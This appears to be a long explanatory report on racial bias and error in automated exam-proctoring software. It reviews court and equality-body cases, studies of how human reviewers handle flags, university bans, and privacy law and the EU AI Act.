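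Breeze had itself asked the Institute whether it could adjust its algorithm to promote diversity. The Institute concluded that the algorithm showed the profiles of non-white users less often. The case was much easier than Pocornie's because Breeze was asking for help with the problem instead of denying it.

Evidence about groups also decided a Dutch court case over student grants. The government agency that pays the grants used automated risk profiles to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. According to the Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025), the District Court of Overijssel found that the system had disproportionately selected students from certain backgrounds without sufficient justification. The court ruled that this was indirect discrimination and refused to admit the evidence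 the agency had gathered this way. The only proctoring case in the table is an earlier one about privacy, in which a court allowed the University of Amsterdam, which is separate from VU, to use such software during the pandemic.

In later advice on AI and equal treatment, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) recommended considering a reversed burden of proof when an organisation cannot explain its AI system. Under the current rule, which the Institute applied to VU, a student must first present facts that suggest discrimination. Under a full reversal, the organisation's inability to explain the software could be enough to require it to prove that it did not discriminate. That would help students who have no research to cite, but it could also expose a small college to complaints about software that only the vendor can explain.

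The March 2026 guidance, which draws on research by Eindhoven University of Technology, still cites the 2022 decision. It uses exam software as an example of how an algorithm that is less accurate for a protected group can lead to indirect discrimination. It does not mention the 2023 ruling, understandably, because only the 2022 decision states a principle that applies to other students.

The guidance advises organisations to settle four things before they calculate anything: what counts as a disadvantage, which groups it might affect, whom to compare them with, and how large a difference calls for action. For a webcam check, the disadvantage is fairly simple to define, because every student sitting at the computer should pass and so every failure is an error. The guidance sets no general limit for an acceptable difference and says that each case needs its own assessment.

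It also warns that statistics from small datasets are often uncertain. For such cases it recommends the Dutch driving rule "when in doubt, don't overtake", by which the Institute means that an organisation should leave out a variable if it can't tell whether the variable discriminates. A face detector has no single variable to leave out, so the closest equivalent would be to let students take the exam without the automated check until someone has tested it properly. VU did not have to meet that standard in 2023.

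## What happens after a student is flagged

Nobody accused Pocornie of cheating, but other students do face accusations after the software flags them. Vendors usually answer that the software only flags and a person decides, which isn't true of every step. Respondus Monitor can keep a student out of an exam because it finds no face, without a person making that decision. The Canadian librarian Ian Linkletter (2025) adds in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* that some proctoring AI can remove a student from an exam with no human oversight.

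The vendors' answer is mostly accurate for accusations of cheating. How well it protects honest students depends on whether someone watches the recordings and can tell a student who is cheating from one who is thinking.

### The Broward College case

In February 2022, a 17-year-old student took a biology exam for an online class at Broward College, a community college in Florida. Honorlock's software flagged her as suspicious. She told The New York Times that she was a Black woman whom an algorithm had wrongfully accused (*Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm*, 2022).

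The accusation came from her professor, whom she had never met. After reviewing the video, the professor told the student in writing that she had frequently looked down and away from the screen before answering questions. The professor gave her a zero and referred the case to the dean of student affairs.

Unlike most accused students, she got to see some of the evidence, a 50-second clip from a recording of about an hour. It shows her scrolling through four questions and apparently looking down after reading each one, once for as long as ten seconds. The log beside the video has at least one red flag, about a minute into the exam. The clip doesn't show what she was looking at, which could have been notes, a phone or the table.

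She contested the accusation in a video meeting with the dean and the professor, explaining that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory. They did not accept this, and the college found her responsible for "noncompliance with directions", let the zero stand and put a warning on her record. A spokeswoman said a first warning would not stop a student from graduating or transferring credits.

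Honorlock replied that it never definitively identifies cheaters and leaves the decision to the instructor and the school. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, told the newspaper that nobody stares at a test the whole time and that schools treat the software's alerts as "the word of God". He had earlier suggested that schools ask outside experts to review evidence of cheating. An expert could not have seen what was below the frame either, but might have said that the clip proved nothing.

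Honorlock uses Amazon's Rekognition to detect faces, and there is no sign that it failed in this case. When The New York Times ran images from the recording through Rekognition, the program reported 99.9% confidence that they contained a face. It also reported 59% confidence that the student was a man, the kind of mistake that Raji and Buolamwini had often found with darker-skinned women. The software correctly detected that she had looked down. The dispute was over the conclusion, drawn by people, that she had looked down to cheat.

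The published evidence neither shows nor rules out that her race influenced them. Buolamwini told the newspaper that the student's race and sex deserved consideration whether or not they had affected the algorithm, because a machine's label can strengthen people's existing suspicions about students of colour. To test whether race played a part, the college would have had to check whether the professor also reported classmates of other races who looked down as often.

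Some flags are much easier to judge. *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020), a paper on the ethics of exam supervision, gives the example of another person taking the student's place, which a reviewer can see at once. A wrong "missing" flag should also be easy to judge, because the reviewer can see the student's face in the picture. Human review should therefore work fairly well for missed detections, the errors most clearly linked to skin tone, but much less well for flags for looking away.

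That may be one reason why few public accusations can be traced to a missed face. One bar exam candidate in California received a notice because ExamSoft had marked him "not present", and the State Bar cleared him. Later accounts can make such cases sound better documented than they are. *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) says Burgess and colleagues found that proctoring software was more likely to wrongly flag darker-skinned students for cheating, leading to false accusations. But Burgess and colleagues had tested face matching on research photos. Such a test can show who would fail an identity check, but not whom a university would accuse. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite work on students with disabilities, who may face unfair accusations because the software treats their gaze or movements as unusual.

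### How many flags anyone reviews

In May 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU announced that it would stop selling software-only proctoring. It planned to move its clients to human proctors by the 2021–22 academic year, according to Kelly (2021). In Higher Ed Dive's summary, ProctorU gave three reasons: clients weren't consistently reviewing the sessions that the software flagged, the technology created more opportunities to implicate students unfairly, and it added to instructors' work.

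*ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (eCampus News, 2021) reports that ProctorU found faculty or administrators reviewed only about 11% of flagged sessions. At that rate, if the software flagged 50 students in a class, someone would check five or six of them. This weakens the vendors' usual answer that people review the flags.

ProctorU also cited an audit at the University of Iowa. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* reports that faculty reviewed 14% of flagged sessions. EFF says the same audit found that 14% of faculty members analysed their results from Proctorio. Either most flagged sessions went unreviewed or most faculty did not review their results. The two measures could differ widely, because 14% of faculty could have covered far more than 14% of the sessions if they taught the largest classes.

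Many of the unreviewed flags probably had no effect on the student, because an instructor who never opens the report will usually not accuse anyone. Instructors may also have picked out the most serious flags to review. The figures therefore don't support EFF's conclusion that schools had been punishing students based on automated results that nobody checked, perhaps most of the time. The 11% figure does show that a vendor can't assume a person has looked at a flag just because its product leaves the decision to a person.

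The low figure is understandable, because a one-hour exam taken by 50 students produces 50 hours of video, and much of what the software flags is trivial. Meazure Learning gives the examples of a student who keeps rubbing their eyes and a dog barking in the background. *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, a ProctorU opinion piece in Times Higher Education, adds that institutions that check the flags often do so incorrectly.

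ProctorU had a commercial reason to say this, because live human proctoring was its original business. But it was also admitting that a product it had been selling did not work as intended, which makes the 11% figure more credible. It is harder to accept the claim by its chief executive, Scott McFarland, quoted by Kelly, that "people can tell when someone is trying to be dishonest". A Dutch experiment published the same year tested that claim.

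### The Twente experiment

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente had 30 computer science students take a mock exam monitored by the software. They told six students to cheat and five to act nervously without cheating. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. The students were paid volunteers, and their marks didn't count.

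Proctorio caught none of the six cheaters. By default, it rates a suspicion level of 60% or more as high and 36 to 59% as medium. No recording reached 60% under the default settings, so it didn't wrongly flag any of the 24 honest students either. Three of the cheaters and six of the honest students had at least one recording in the medium range. The two highest levels, 51% and 49%, belonged to honest students.

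The researchers, who knew which six students had cheated, then adjusted the settings to try to expose them. For three of the six, no combination of settings put the student in the top fifth of suspicion levels, the group that Eindhoven University of Technology recommends reviewing by hand.

Six staff members reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had been told to cheat. They caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. The cheater they caught had got answers from a friend over a voice call. Her recordings showed obvious trouble because Proctorio had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens. Looking down was enough for a zero in the Broward case, but in Twente both the software and the reviewer missed a student who used paper notes and looked up answers on his phone.

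The reviewers used the software's suspicion levels to decide how closely to check each recording. They watched a recording in full only if its level was above 30. For levels from 21 to 30 they looked at the peaks that Proctorio had marked, and below that they made spot checks. Three of the six cheaters scored 25 or less, so nobody watched their whole recordings. Universities would normally use the product this way, so the software's mistakes can lead to mistakes by the reviewer. But the reviewers also missed two of the three cheaters whose recordings they watched in full.

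The reviewers described the work as very boring and found it hard to concentrate for long. The laptop cameras didn't show anything below the chest, and the room scans were often blurred or left out the desk. Some students received many flags for looking away because they were restless or working out an answer on paper. Sometimes the ID picture was too unclear for the reviewer to recognise the student, which is a problem for any system that relies on a person to compare faces.

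Bergmans and colleagues concluded that Proctorio's ability to detect cheating was very close to zero, but six cheaters are too few to support such a precise estimate. If the software caught 40% of cheaters like these, it would still miss all six about 5% of the time. The absence of false flags among the 24 honest students is also weaker evidence than it looks, because software that wrongly flagged 12% of honest students would flag none of the 24 about 5% of the time.

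The cheaters were also unusually capable, since they studied computer science, could discuss their plans with each other, and had been asked to focus on technical methods such as running the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer. A Proctorio spokesperson, David Lux, referred Motherboard to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. The sample's size and makeup are fair reasons not to apply the exact result to all students. However, the researchers had asked for technical methods partly because an earlier, informal test suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets.

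Software that catches few cheaters could still deter them, and most of the Twente students thought it would. Bergmans and colleagues called this a placebo effect. They cite research on two online courses in which average scores fell by 10 to 20% after the courses began using Respondus Monitor. The drop suggests that some students had cheated before, though stress from being watched could also have lowered the scores. Deterrence might justify using the software, but it does not make a flag stronger evidence that a student cheated.

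The experiment is relevant here because it tested the reviewers, who are supposed to correct the face detector's errors. It did not compare skin tones.

### How reviewers respond to a false alert

The Twente reviewers were staff doing an unfamiliar job. Duolingo, which sells an online English test that universities use for admissions, employs trained proctors to watch recordings after the test. Duolingo says they review every session individually, which would avoid the problem of flags that nobody checks.

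Duolingo reports that its trained proctors disagreed more often about whether someone had looked away excessively than about plagiarism. Some proctors were consistently lenient and others consistently strict, according to the study's abstract, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *Educational Measurement on Remote Proctoring*. One proctor may therefore clear a student flagged for looking down, while another reports the student. Duolingo retrained proctors whose decisions were unusual, and by one measure the variation in judgments about looking away fell by more than half.

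Belzak and colleagues found in the study of Duolingo's proctors described earlier that nationality can matter too. They also tentatively found that AI signals reduce this bias, which gives the vendors some support. The signals might help because a shared alert makes different proctors look for the same thing.

A later experiment, reported in *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), makes that less reassuring. The researchers inserted fake AI alerts into Duolingo's normal review work without telling the proctors. The alerts indicated "copy-typing", meaning that a person's typing rhythm suggested they were copying text instead of composing it. Each of the two rounds used 170 sessions in which the software had raised no such alert, proctors had found no misconduct, and Duolingo had already certified the score.

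In the first round, in early 2025, proctors upheld 50% of the fake alerts. A few of the flagged test takers may have cheated unnoticed, but hardly half of them, so the alerts themselves must have changed how proctors interpreted the video. The guidelines made this easier by listing irregular typing as evidence, which let proctors confirm an alert by citing the same typing that had supposedly triggered it.

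Duolingo then removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In the second round, in July 2025, they rejected 71%. The table shows how often they upheld fake alerts against test takers of different nationalities. "Western" here means American, Canadian and French.

| Test takers | Upheld under the original guidelines | Upheld under the revised guidelines |
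|---|---|---|
| Western | 32% | 13% |
| Chinese | 82% | 29% |
| Indian | 60% | 42% |
| Everyone | 50% | 29% |

In the first round, proctors upheld fake alerts against Chinese test takers about 2.6 times as often as against Western ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. The revision greatly reduced this gap, and what remained could have been due to chance. In the second round, the gap between Indian and Western test takers was 29 points and statistically significant. Each nationality group had only 15 to 30 test takers per round, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

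How many people these errors affect depends on how often the software raises false alerts. At the setting used in the experiment, the copy-typing detector flags about 1% of people who aren't copying, or 10 of every 1,000 honest test takers. With the original guidelines, proctors would uphold about three of those 10 alerts if the test takers were Western and eight if they were Chinese. With the revised guidelines, they would uphold about one and three, respectively. Proctors might find real false alerts harder to reject than the experiment's fake ones, since the detector must have found something unusual about the typing.

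With the revision, proctors also rejected 13% of the genuine alerts from Duolingo's software, instead of 9%. Nobody knows how many of those test takers had cheated, so the increase could mean that proctors missed more cheaters, cleared more honest people, or both.

The researchers in both studies work for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its test is secure and fair. But the company published results unflattering to its own proctors, which is some reason to trust the findings. The experiment concerned typing and nationality, not faces and skin tone, and a proctor who sees a face in the video should find a wrong "missing" flag easier to dismiss than a typing alert. The experiment still shows that human reviewers can introduce a gap between groups even when alerts are distributed at random.

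Duolingo presents it as good news that about 90% of proctors agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. The detector may well be that accurate, but agreement would also be high if proctors tended to accept the software's results.

### Why most flagged students can be honest

Reviewers might be less inclined to believe a flag if they knew how few flagged students have cheated. The share of flagged students who cheated depends on how common cheating is and how accurate the software is. In a hypothetical exam with 1,000 students, 20 cheat. The software flags 12 of the 20 cheaters (60%) and 98 of the 980 honest students (10%), so only 12 of the 110 flagged students, or 11%, have cheated.

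The general formula is:

share of flagged students who cheated = c × h ÷ (c × h + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of students who cheat, h is the share of cheaters the software flags, and f is the share of honest students it flags. In the example, c is 0.02, h is 0.6 and f is 0.1.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 students cheats at the same rate, but the software flags its honest members twice as often because it keeps losing track of their faces.

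| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters flagged (of 20) | 12 | 12 |
| Honest students flagged (of 980) | 98 | 196 |
| Share of flagged students who cheated | 11% | 6% |
| Honest students accused if reviewers dismiss half the false flags | 49 | 98 |
| Honest students accused if reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags | 5 | 10 |

A flag is weaker evidence against a student in group B, but it looks the same on the instructor's screen. An instructor who treats all flags alike will give students in group B too little benefit of the doubt. One who notices only that group B has more flags may wrongly conclude that its students cheat more.

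Careful review greatly reduces the number of honest students accused in both groups, from 98 to 10 in group B. But the ratio between the groups stays the same if reviewers dismiss the same share of false flags in each. If reviewers were as uneven as Duolingo's proctors in the first round, upholding 32% of the false flags in group A and 82% in group B, they would accuse 31 honest students in group A and 161 in group B, widening the gap from twofold in flags to fivefold in accusations.

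Reviewers could also narrow the gap. If all the extra flags in group B were for faces plainly visible in the recordings, a reviewer who watched the recordings could dismiss them all, and the two groups would end up equal. But at the 11% review rate that ProctorU found, about 23 of group B's 208 flagged students would get a review, and if instructors chose at random, only one or two of those would be cheaters.

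A dismissed flag can still leave a student worse off. The Louisville researchers found that darker-skinned students more often received a medium or high review priority. An instructor may watch more of such a recording, and is then more likely to notice something ambiguous, such as the student looking down. The software's original mistake could then lead to an accusation unrelated to face detection, and a record of the case would mention only that the student looked down.

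The 11% in the example depends on the assumption that 2% of students cheat. If 20% cheated, 60% of the flagged students in group A and 43% in group B would be cheaters. In the Twente experiment, three of the nine students with a medium suspicion level were cheaters, but only because the researchers had told a fifth of the participants to cheat. At the same flagging rates in an exam where 2% cheat, about 4% of the students with that suspicion level would be cheaters. The Twente numbers are too small for this to be a forecast, but a vendor's test with many staged cheaters can likewise make flags seem much more reliable than they would be in a real class.

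*A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (Fauss and Choi, 2025) proposes limiting the false alarm rate in each group separately. Fauss and Choi work at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests. With a limit of 10%, the software in the example would be acceptable for group A but not for group B. The vendor could then improve the detector or make it less likely to flag students in group B, though it might then catch fewer than 12 of that group's cheaters.

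Separate settings would require telling the software each student's group, which many universities would not want to do. They could instead measure false alarms on volunteers and turn off any type of flag whose false alarm rate exceeds the limit for any group. Turning off "missing" flags would lose few correct ones if most of them are wrong, but it would also let a student who really did leave the room go unnoticed.

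## How universities and lawmakers responded

Careful review can catch many false flags, but it takes a lot of staff time. In early 2021 several universities instead stopped using automated proctoring or restricted it to a few courses. Students had complained about bias, privacy, accessibility and stress, so it is often hard to tell how much concerns about bias influenced these decisions. Most American lawsuits over proctoring were about privacy. The European Union's AI Act addresses bias in exam monitoring, but its main duties do not apply until December 2027.

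### Illinois let an emergency contract run out

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign began using Proctorio in spring 2020 under an emergency contract, and announced in January 2021 that it would not renew the contract after that summer. According to Inside Higher Ed (2021), the memo to faculty cited "significant accessibility concerns" and worries about privacy, data security and equity. The campus coordinator for the Americans with Disabilities Act co-wrote the memo. A student petition against Proctorio, with more than 1,000 signatures, was mainly about privacy.

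Racial bias was therefore at most part of what the university meant by "equity". Vice provost Kevin Pitts, who co-wrote the memo, said Illinois was less "cutting ties" with Proctorio than reminding faculty that an emergency licence was about to end. He estimated that a few hundred professors had used the software. The university had long used ProctorU for some fully online degrees.

Until its contract with Proctorio ended, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign expected instructors to accommodate students who raised accessibility issues, according to The EDU Ledger's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to Stop Using Proctorio*. If the software kept failing to detect a student's face because of dark skin, the student might have had to persuade an instructor that this was an accessibility issue.

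The University of Illinois (2021) suggested Zoom to instructors as one alternative to Proctorio, and the campus had a computer testing centre. Ahmed Elbanna, an engineering professor who had never used Proctorio, set take-home exams and discussed the answers with each student for 15 to 20 minutes. His method needs no face detection and shows whether students understand their own answers, but the conversations would take 50 to 67 hours for a class of 200.

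### British Columbia restricted the software because of bias

In summer 2020, a group of students, faculty and staff at the University of British Columbia (UBC) wrote principles asking instructors to use proctoring software only if no other kind of assessment would work. In January 2021, UBC admitted in its *Update to the community on remote proctoring software, including Proctorio* that the principles alone were "not enough to promote significant change". It still extended its Proctorio licence for the rest of the term while a committee of its Vancouver Senate, which governs academic matters on that campus, consulted on possible limits.

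In the week of the Senate's vote, the student newspaper, The Ubyssey, printed *UBC needs to restrict discriminatory remote invigilation software*, a letter from Gavin Gordon, a former co-president of the UBC Black Student Union. Gordon wrote that Proctorio could not detect his face before an exam in spring 2020. He tried a plain background, more light and different angles, but nothing worked. When his white roommate tried the same check, the software detected the roommate's face at once.

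Gordon's comparison is more informative than most individual accounts because both men used the same webcam. But it involved only two faces, which may have differed in other ways, such as hair or glasses. Proctorio's live chat, which the company presents as the remedy for failed detection, gave Gordon a standard answer that didn't help. His professor eventually had to turn off the webcam requirement, and another professor made him a separate exam without Proctorio.

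On 17 March 2021 the UBC Vancouver Senate told faculties to stop using remote proctoring tools that involve automated recording and algorithmic analysis, except where an outside accreditation body explicitly required them. According to the Senate's *Minutes of 17 March 2021* (2021), Joanne Fox, who presented the motion, said her committee had considered a later start date but rejected it because of concerns about racial discrimination.

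Sue Forwell, a senator from a health programme, asked for a delay until 10 May. Final exams were three weeks away, and she said that at least five programmes, including her own, would have trouble adjusting in time. Eshana Bhangu replied that if senators acknowledged the software was discriminatory, they shouldn't tolerate it for another month. The Senate rejected the delay by 45 votes to 14. Only about 4% of UBC courses were thought to use such software, so the decision mainly affected a few professional programmes.

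Another senator, Carol Jaeger, said that instructors could address the concerns by changing how they used the software. She also said she had heard at an engineering accreditation meeting that 25% of students admitted to academic misconduct during the pandemic, compared with 5% before. Turning off detection might have spared students like Gordon, but the university had already found that guidance alone had little effect. The minutes of the debate contain no error rates for Proctorio, so the vote shows how seriously senators took the complaints but is not separate evidence of how often the software failed.

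The university promised extra teaching assistants and advice on other assessments (Bates, 2021, *Message to the community regarding Senate vote on use of remote proctoring software*). Its other main campus adopted the same restriction eight days later (UBC Okanagan, 2021). For arts courses in Vancouver, UBC Arts ISIT's *Update on Proctorio & Alternate Exam Technologies* suggested combining Zoom with Respondus's LockDown Browser, which keeps students from leaving the exam page. With this setup, a person watches the students, so no face detector can block them from the exam.

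York University in Toronto restricted online proctoring a month before UBC did, according to the York University Senate's *COVID-19 Pandemic and Academic Continuity* (2021). York's exceptions are broader than UBC's. The student newspaper Excalibur reported that they also cover courses whose learning outcomes cannot be assessed without online proctoring, and that both the dean or principal and the vice-provost must approve them. Neither university made its exceptions depend on the software's error rates, so a dark-skinned student in an exempt course could have the same trouble as Gordon.

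### Proctorio's suit against Ian Linkletter

While UBC was debating what to do about Proctorio, the company was suing one of the university's employees. Ian Linkletter, the librarian who later wrote about the ethics of proctoring, was then a learning technology specialist in UBC's education faculty. In August 2020 he created a test course with himself as the instructor, which gave him access to Proctorio's help centre. He then posted links on Twitter to seven of the company's instructional videos. The videos were "unlisted" on YouTube, so only people with the link could find them.

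Proctorio disabled the links and sued Linkletter on 1 September for breach of confidence and copyright infringement. The next day, without notifying him, it obtained an injunction that barred him from sharing material from its online platform. Linkletter argued that the suit was meant to silence his criticism. He asked the court to dismiss it under British Columbia's Protection of Public Participation Act, which lets judges end some lawsuits over speech on matters of public interest.

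In 2022, the trial court dismissed two parts of Proctorio's case against Linkletter and narrowed the injunction, but let the rest go ahead. The province's Court of Appeal unanimously agreed. Fenlon (2023) explains in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* that Proctorio did not have to prove its claims at this stage, only to show "grounds to believe" that they had substantial merit and that Linkletter had no valid defence. The trial court had accepted that much of the information was already public, but only in a "diffuse and scattered" form. It considered the harm to Proctorio limited, but gave it more weight than the public interest in protecting the links, because Linkletter could have expressed his views without them. The Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear a further appeal.

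In *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024), Proctorio's law firm, Fasken, presents the case as one about confidential and copyrighted material, which accurately describes the legal claims. The outcome of the appeal did not depend on whether Proctorio's detector was biased, and the parties settled before a court could decide at trial whether Linkletter had broken the law.

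In a talk that BCcampus (2025) published in October, Linkletter said the lawsuit was still going on, but the parties settled soon afterwards. Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos*, which quotes Ars Technica, reports that no money changed hands and that the other terms are confidential. The injunction against posting Proctorio's help-centre and instructional materials became permanent. Linkletter wrote that there were no other restrictions on his freedom of expression.

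As of 2026, the suit is over but the injunction remains, though it doesn't prevent anyone from testing the detector or publishing the results. The cost of the case may discourage critics more than the injunction does. Linkletter said he had put his life savings into his defence "ten times over", and he relied on donations until a law firm represented him for free in the last year.

### Who still uses automated proctoring

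UBC still pays for Proctorio, and its accounts show $46,540 spent on the software in the 2025 financial year (Linkletter, 2025). Linkletter objected that UBC had banned Proctorio, but the payment doesn't necessarily break the Senate's rule, which has always had an exception for accreditation. The total doesn't show which courses used the software.

The British Columbia Institute of Technology, where Linkletter now works, addresses bias more directly by requiring an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a procedure developed by the Canadian government, before a committee can approve a proctoring system. Linkletter explains that the assessment covers bias and automated decisions and must include a plan to reduce harm. How well this works will depend partly on whether vendors supply error rates by skin tone.

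Automated proctoring remains common elsewhere. Respondus says about 1,500 colleges and universities use Respondus Monitor. Many of them let individual instructors decide whether to turn it on. California's bar exam, by contrast, has returned to test centres because of technical failures in February 2025 rather than bias.

AI assistants have weakened some of the alternatives that universities recommended in 2021. A student can now give a take-home question to an assistant and hand in a good answer, which makes follow-up conversations like Elbanna's much more important. Locking the browser and watching students over Zoom doesn't stop them from using a phone outside the camera's view. Automated proctoring has the same weakness. In the Twente experiment, a student looked up answers on his phone without being caught.

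Smart glasses are even harder to detect remotely. A student wearing glasses with a camera in the frame and a display in the lens could read answers while appearing to look at the exam. The student's face would be pointing in the right direction, so a face detector would find nothing to flag.

AI glasses also threaten exams held in person. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports an assessment expert's warning that wearable AI has dealt a "death blow" to exams as we know them. The expert called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and said banning the technology would not solve the problem. Still, an invigilator in an exam hall can ask to inspect a student's glasses, which is much harder to do through a webcam.

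Universities could therefore move exams back into halls, where students don't depend on a face detector, more from fear of cheating than from concern about bias. Students who can't travel to campus would still need a remote option. Vendors could respond to smart glasses by checking students' eyes and eyewear more closely, but this could produce new false flags. Glasses were already one explanation for Pocornie's delayed login.

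### The senators' letter and the vendors' answers

In December 2020, six Democratic US senators sent a letter to ExamSoft, Proctorio and ProctorU. They asked how the companies made sure their monitoring was accurate for students of every skin tone, and how many race- or gender-related complaints they had received about facial recognition. The letter could not compel the companies to publish data.

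Proctorio answered that it knew of fewer than five complaints suggesting that race had caused a detection problem. It attributed all of them to lighting or the webcam's position or quality. It gave the example of a darker-skinned test taker whom the software failed to find in 2020. A support employee asked the person to move back from the webcam, and the check then worked.

This shows that distance from the camera mattered, but it doesn't rule out skin tone as a second cause. A lighter-skinned person might have passed in the original position. Gordon had tried that kind of comparison with his roommate, but Proctorio did not mention making one.

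The company also wrote that its software makes no inaccurate decisions about cheating because it makes no decisions about cheating. That is narrowly true, but a student whose face the software does not detect still has to deal with a failed check or a flag.

ProctorU (2020) reported fewer than fifteen inquiries about facial recognition in 4.4 million tests, most of them caused by a technical fault. It said it had found "no evidence of bias" in the face comparison it used to check identity. But complaints are a poor measure of errors. If each test had involved one automated comparison, and one in 1,000 had wrongly rejected a genuine test taker, there would have been 4,400 errors. Many test takers may never have noticed an error, because ProctorU said that human proctors made the final decision about identity. Fifteen inquiries are also too few to reveal a difference between racial groups.

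ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, summarized the company's answer in *Responding to Senators*. He says that only "a very small percentage" of the difficulties arose for users whose equipment met the company's minimum requirements, but he doesn't give the percentage or the number of difficulties. He also points to deferred identification, which solves the access problem but would not remove any disparity in failed checks.

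EFF called ProctorU's complaint figure very unlikely. It asked all three companies to publish how many recordings people review and how many flags they dismiss, and urged the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission to follow up on the companies' claims. Senator Richard Blumenthal told TechCrunch that the answers were a first step but that "much more transparency is needed". The letter led to useful public statements, including Proctorio's commitment to an outside audit, but not to the release of error rates by skin tone.

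### The computing society's principles

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society with more than 100,000 members, took a broader approach two years later. In a statement for its US policy committee, Kang, Epstein and colleagues (2022) set out principles for vendors and institutions, though institutions are not required to follow them.

The introduction mentions doubts that the software is racially impartial and cites *Gender Shades*, which tested software that guesses a person's sex, not proctoring software. It also says the University of Illinois decided to stop remote proctoring, although the university was only dropping Proctorio. The section on equity begins by requiring systems to be fair to all test takers, but its examples are homelessness, slow internet, crowded homes, old computers and fees. These problems can affect racial groups unequally, but solving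 them would not make software better at detecting faces with dark skin.

Some of the other principles would help more. Kang and colleagues recommend a preview that shows test takers what the software will detect in their surroundings and what it might flag, so that they can fix problems before the exam. If the preview also covered face detection, a student could learn days in advance that the software kept failing to detect their face. The principles also say that institutions should be cautious about relying on AI that has not been through rigorous peer review and should give accused students all the relevant data, whereas the Broward student saw only a 50-second clip.

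According to the statement, vendors should also promise not to use copyright or confidentiality claims to silence legitimate criticism. It cites Proctorio's dispute with Erik Johnson, but the principle would also apply to a case like Linkletter's.

One privacy principle could make bias harder to measure. Kang and colleagues say vendors should never retain data for any purpose, even if it is anonymous. Respondus considers real exam recordings the best material for fairness tests, but a vendor that strictly followed the principle could not keep them. Vendors could still recruit volunteers for separate tests, though this would cost more.

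### Privacy suits in the United States

Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting identifiers such as scans of face geometry. People can sue for damages if a company does not comply.

Charles Hines filed a proposed class action against Proctorio under this law in June 2021, alleging, among other things, that the company had not obtained informed written consent. The two sides agreed to dismiss the case in a *Stipulation of Dismissal* filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Other plaintiffs sued ProctorU after a data breach that affected nearly 500,000 users. They alleged that some of the biometric data dated back to 2012, according to EFF.

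Universities themselves have had a strong defence, because the law exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. In *Duerr v. Bradley University* and *Powell v. DePaul University*, both decided in 2022, federal judges found that the universities counted as financial institutions because of their role in student lending, and dismissed students' claims about online proctoring.

These suits were about consent, so they couldn't do much about bias. A company that obtained proper consent could comply with the law even if its software failed far more often on dark skin. The law could even encourage vendors to use face detection alone, since software that doesn't measure facial features to recognise people is less likely to collect a biometric identifier. That would protect privacy but wouldn't address most of the documented failures in proctoring, which are detection failures.

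In December 2020, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the attorney general of Washington, DC, to take action against Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. Its complaint, *In re Online Test Proctoring Companies*, accuses the companies of collecting too much personal data and relying on "opaque, unproven, and potentially biased AI analysis". The complaint relied on consumer protection law, which can cover privacy as well as misleading claims about how well a product works. "Potentially biased" is a fair description of what was known in 2020, before the Louisville study.

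*Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, the best-known American court decision on remote exams, concerned a room scan, not face detection or recognition. Before a chemistry test in February 2021, the public university had a student, Aaron Ogletree, show his bedroom to the webcam. In August 2022, a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. Kang and colleagues cite the ruling as a challenge to broad data collection. Students at public universities can use it to argue against room scans, but it doesn't help students whose faces the software can't find.

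### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" as a high-risk use. According to its preamble, AI in education can perpetuate discrimination, including against people of certain racial or ethnic origins. The Act applies to American vendors if they sell their software in the EU.

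The table shows the main duties.

| Duty | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Vendor | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce likely bias |
| Accuracy | Vendor | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| Logging | Vendor and university | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
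| Human oversight | Vendor and university | Design the system so that people can override it, and assign trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Rights assessment | Public universities and others providing public services | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use |

The data rules address one of the main arguments about Proctorio's detector. Data must suit the setting where the system will be used, so a vendor could not rely only on photos from the internet if students use webcams in dim bedrooms. The Act also permits vendors, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. It sets no maximum error rate or disparity, so regulators and standards bodies will have to define "appropriate" accuracy.

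Logs would help investigate a complaint, but the six-month minimum for keeping them is short. VU Amsterdam took seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, and a university that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them by then.

The Act's oversight rules require vendors to make reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. But the Act does not require a person to watch every flagged recording. Training alone may not solve the problem, since Duolingo's trained proctors at first upheld half the fake alerts.

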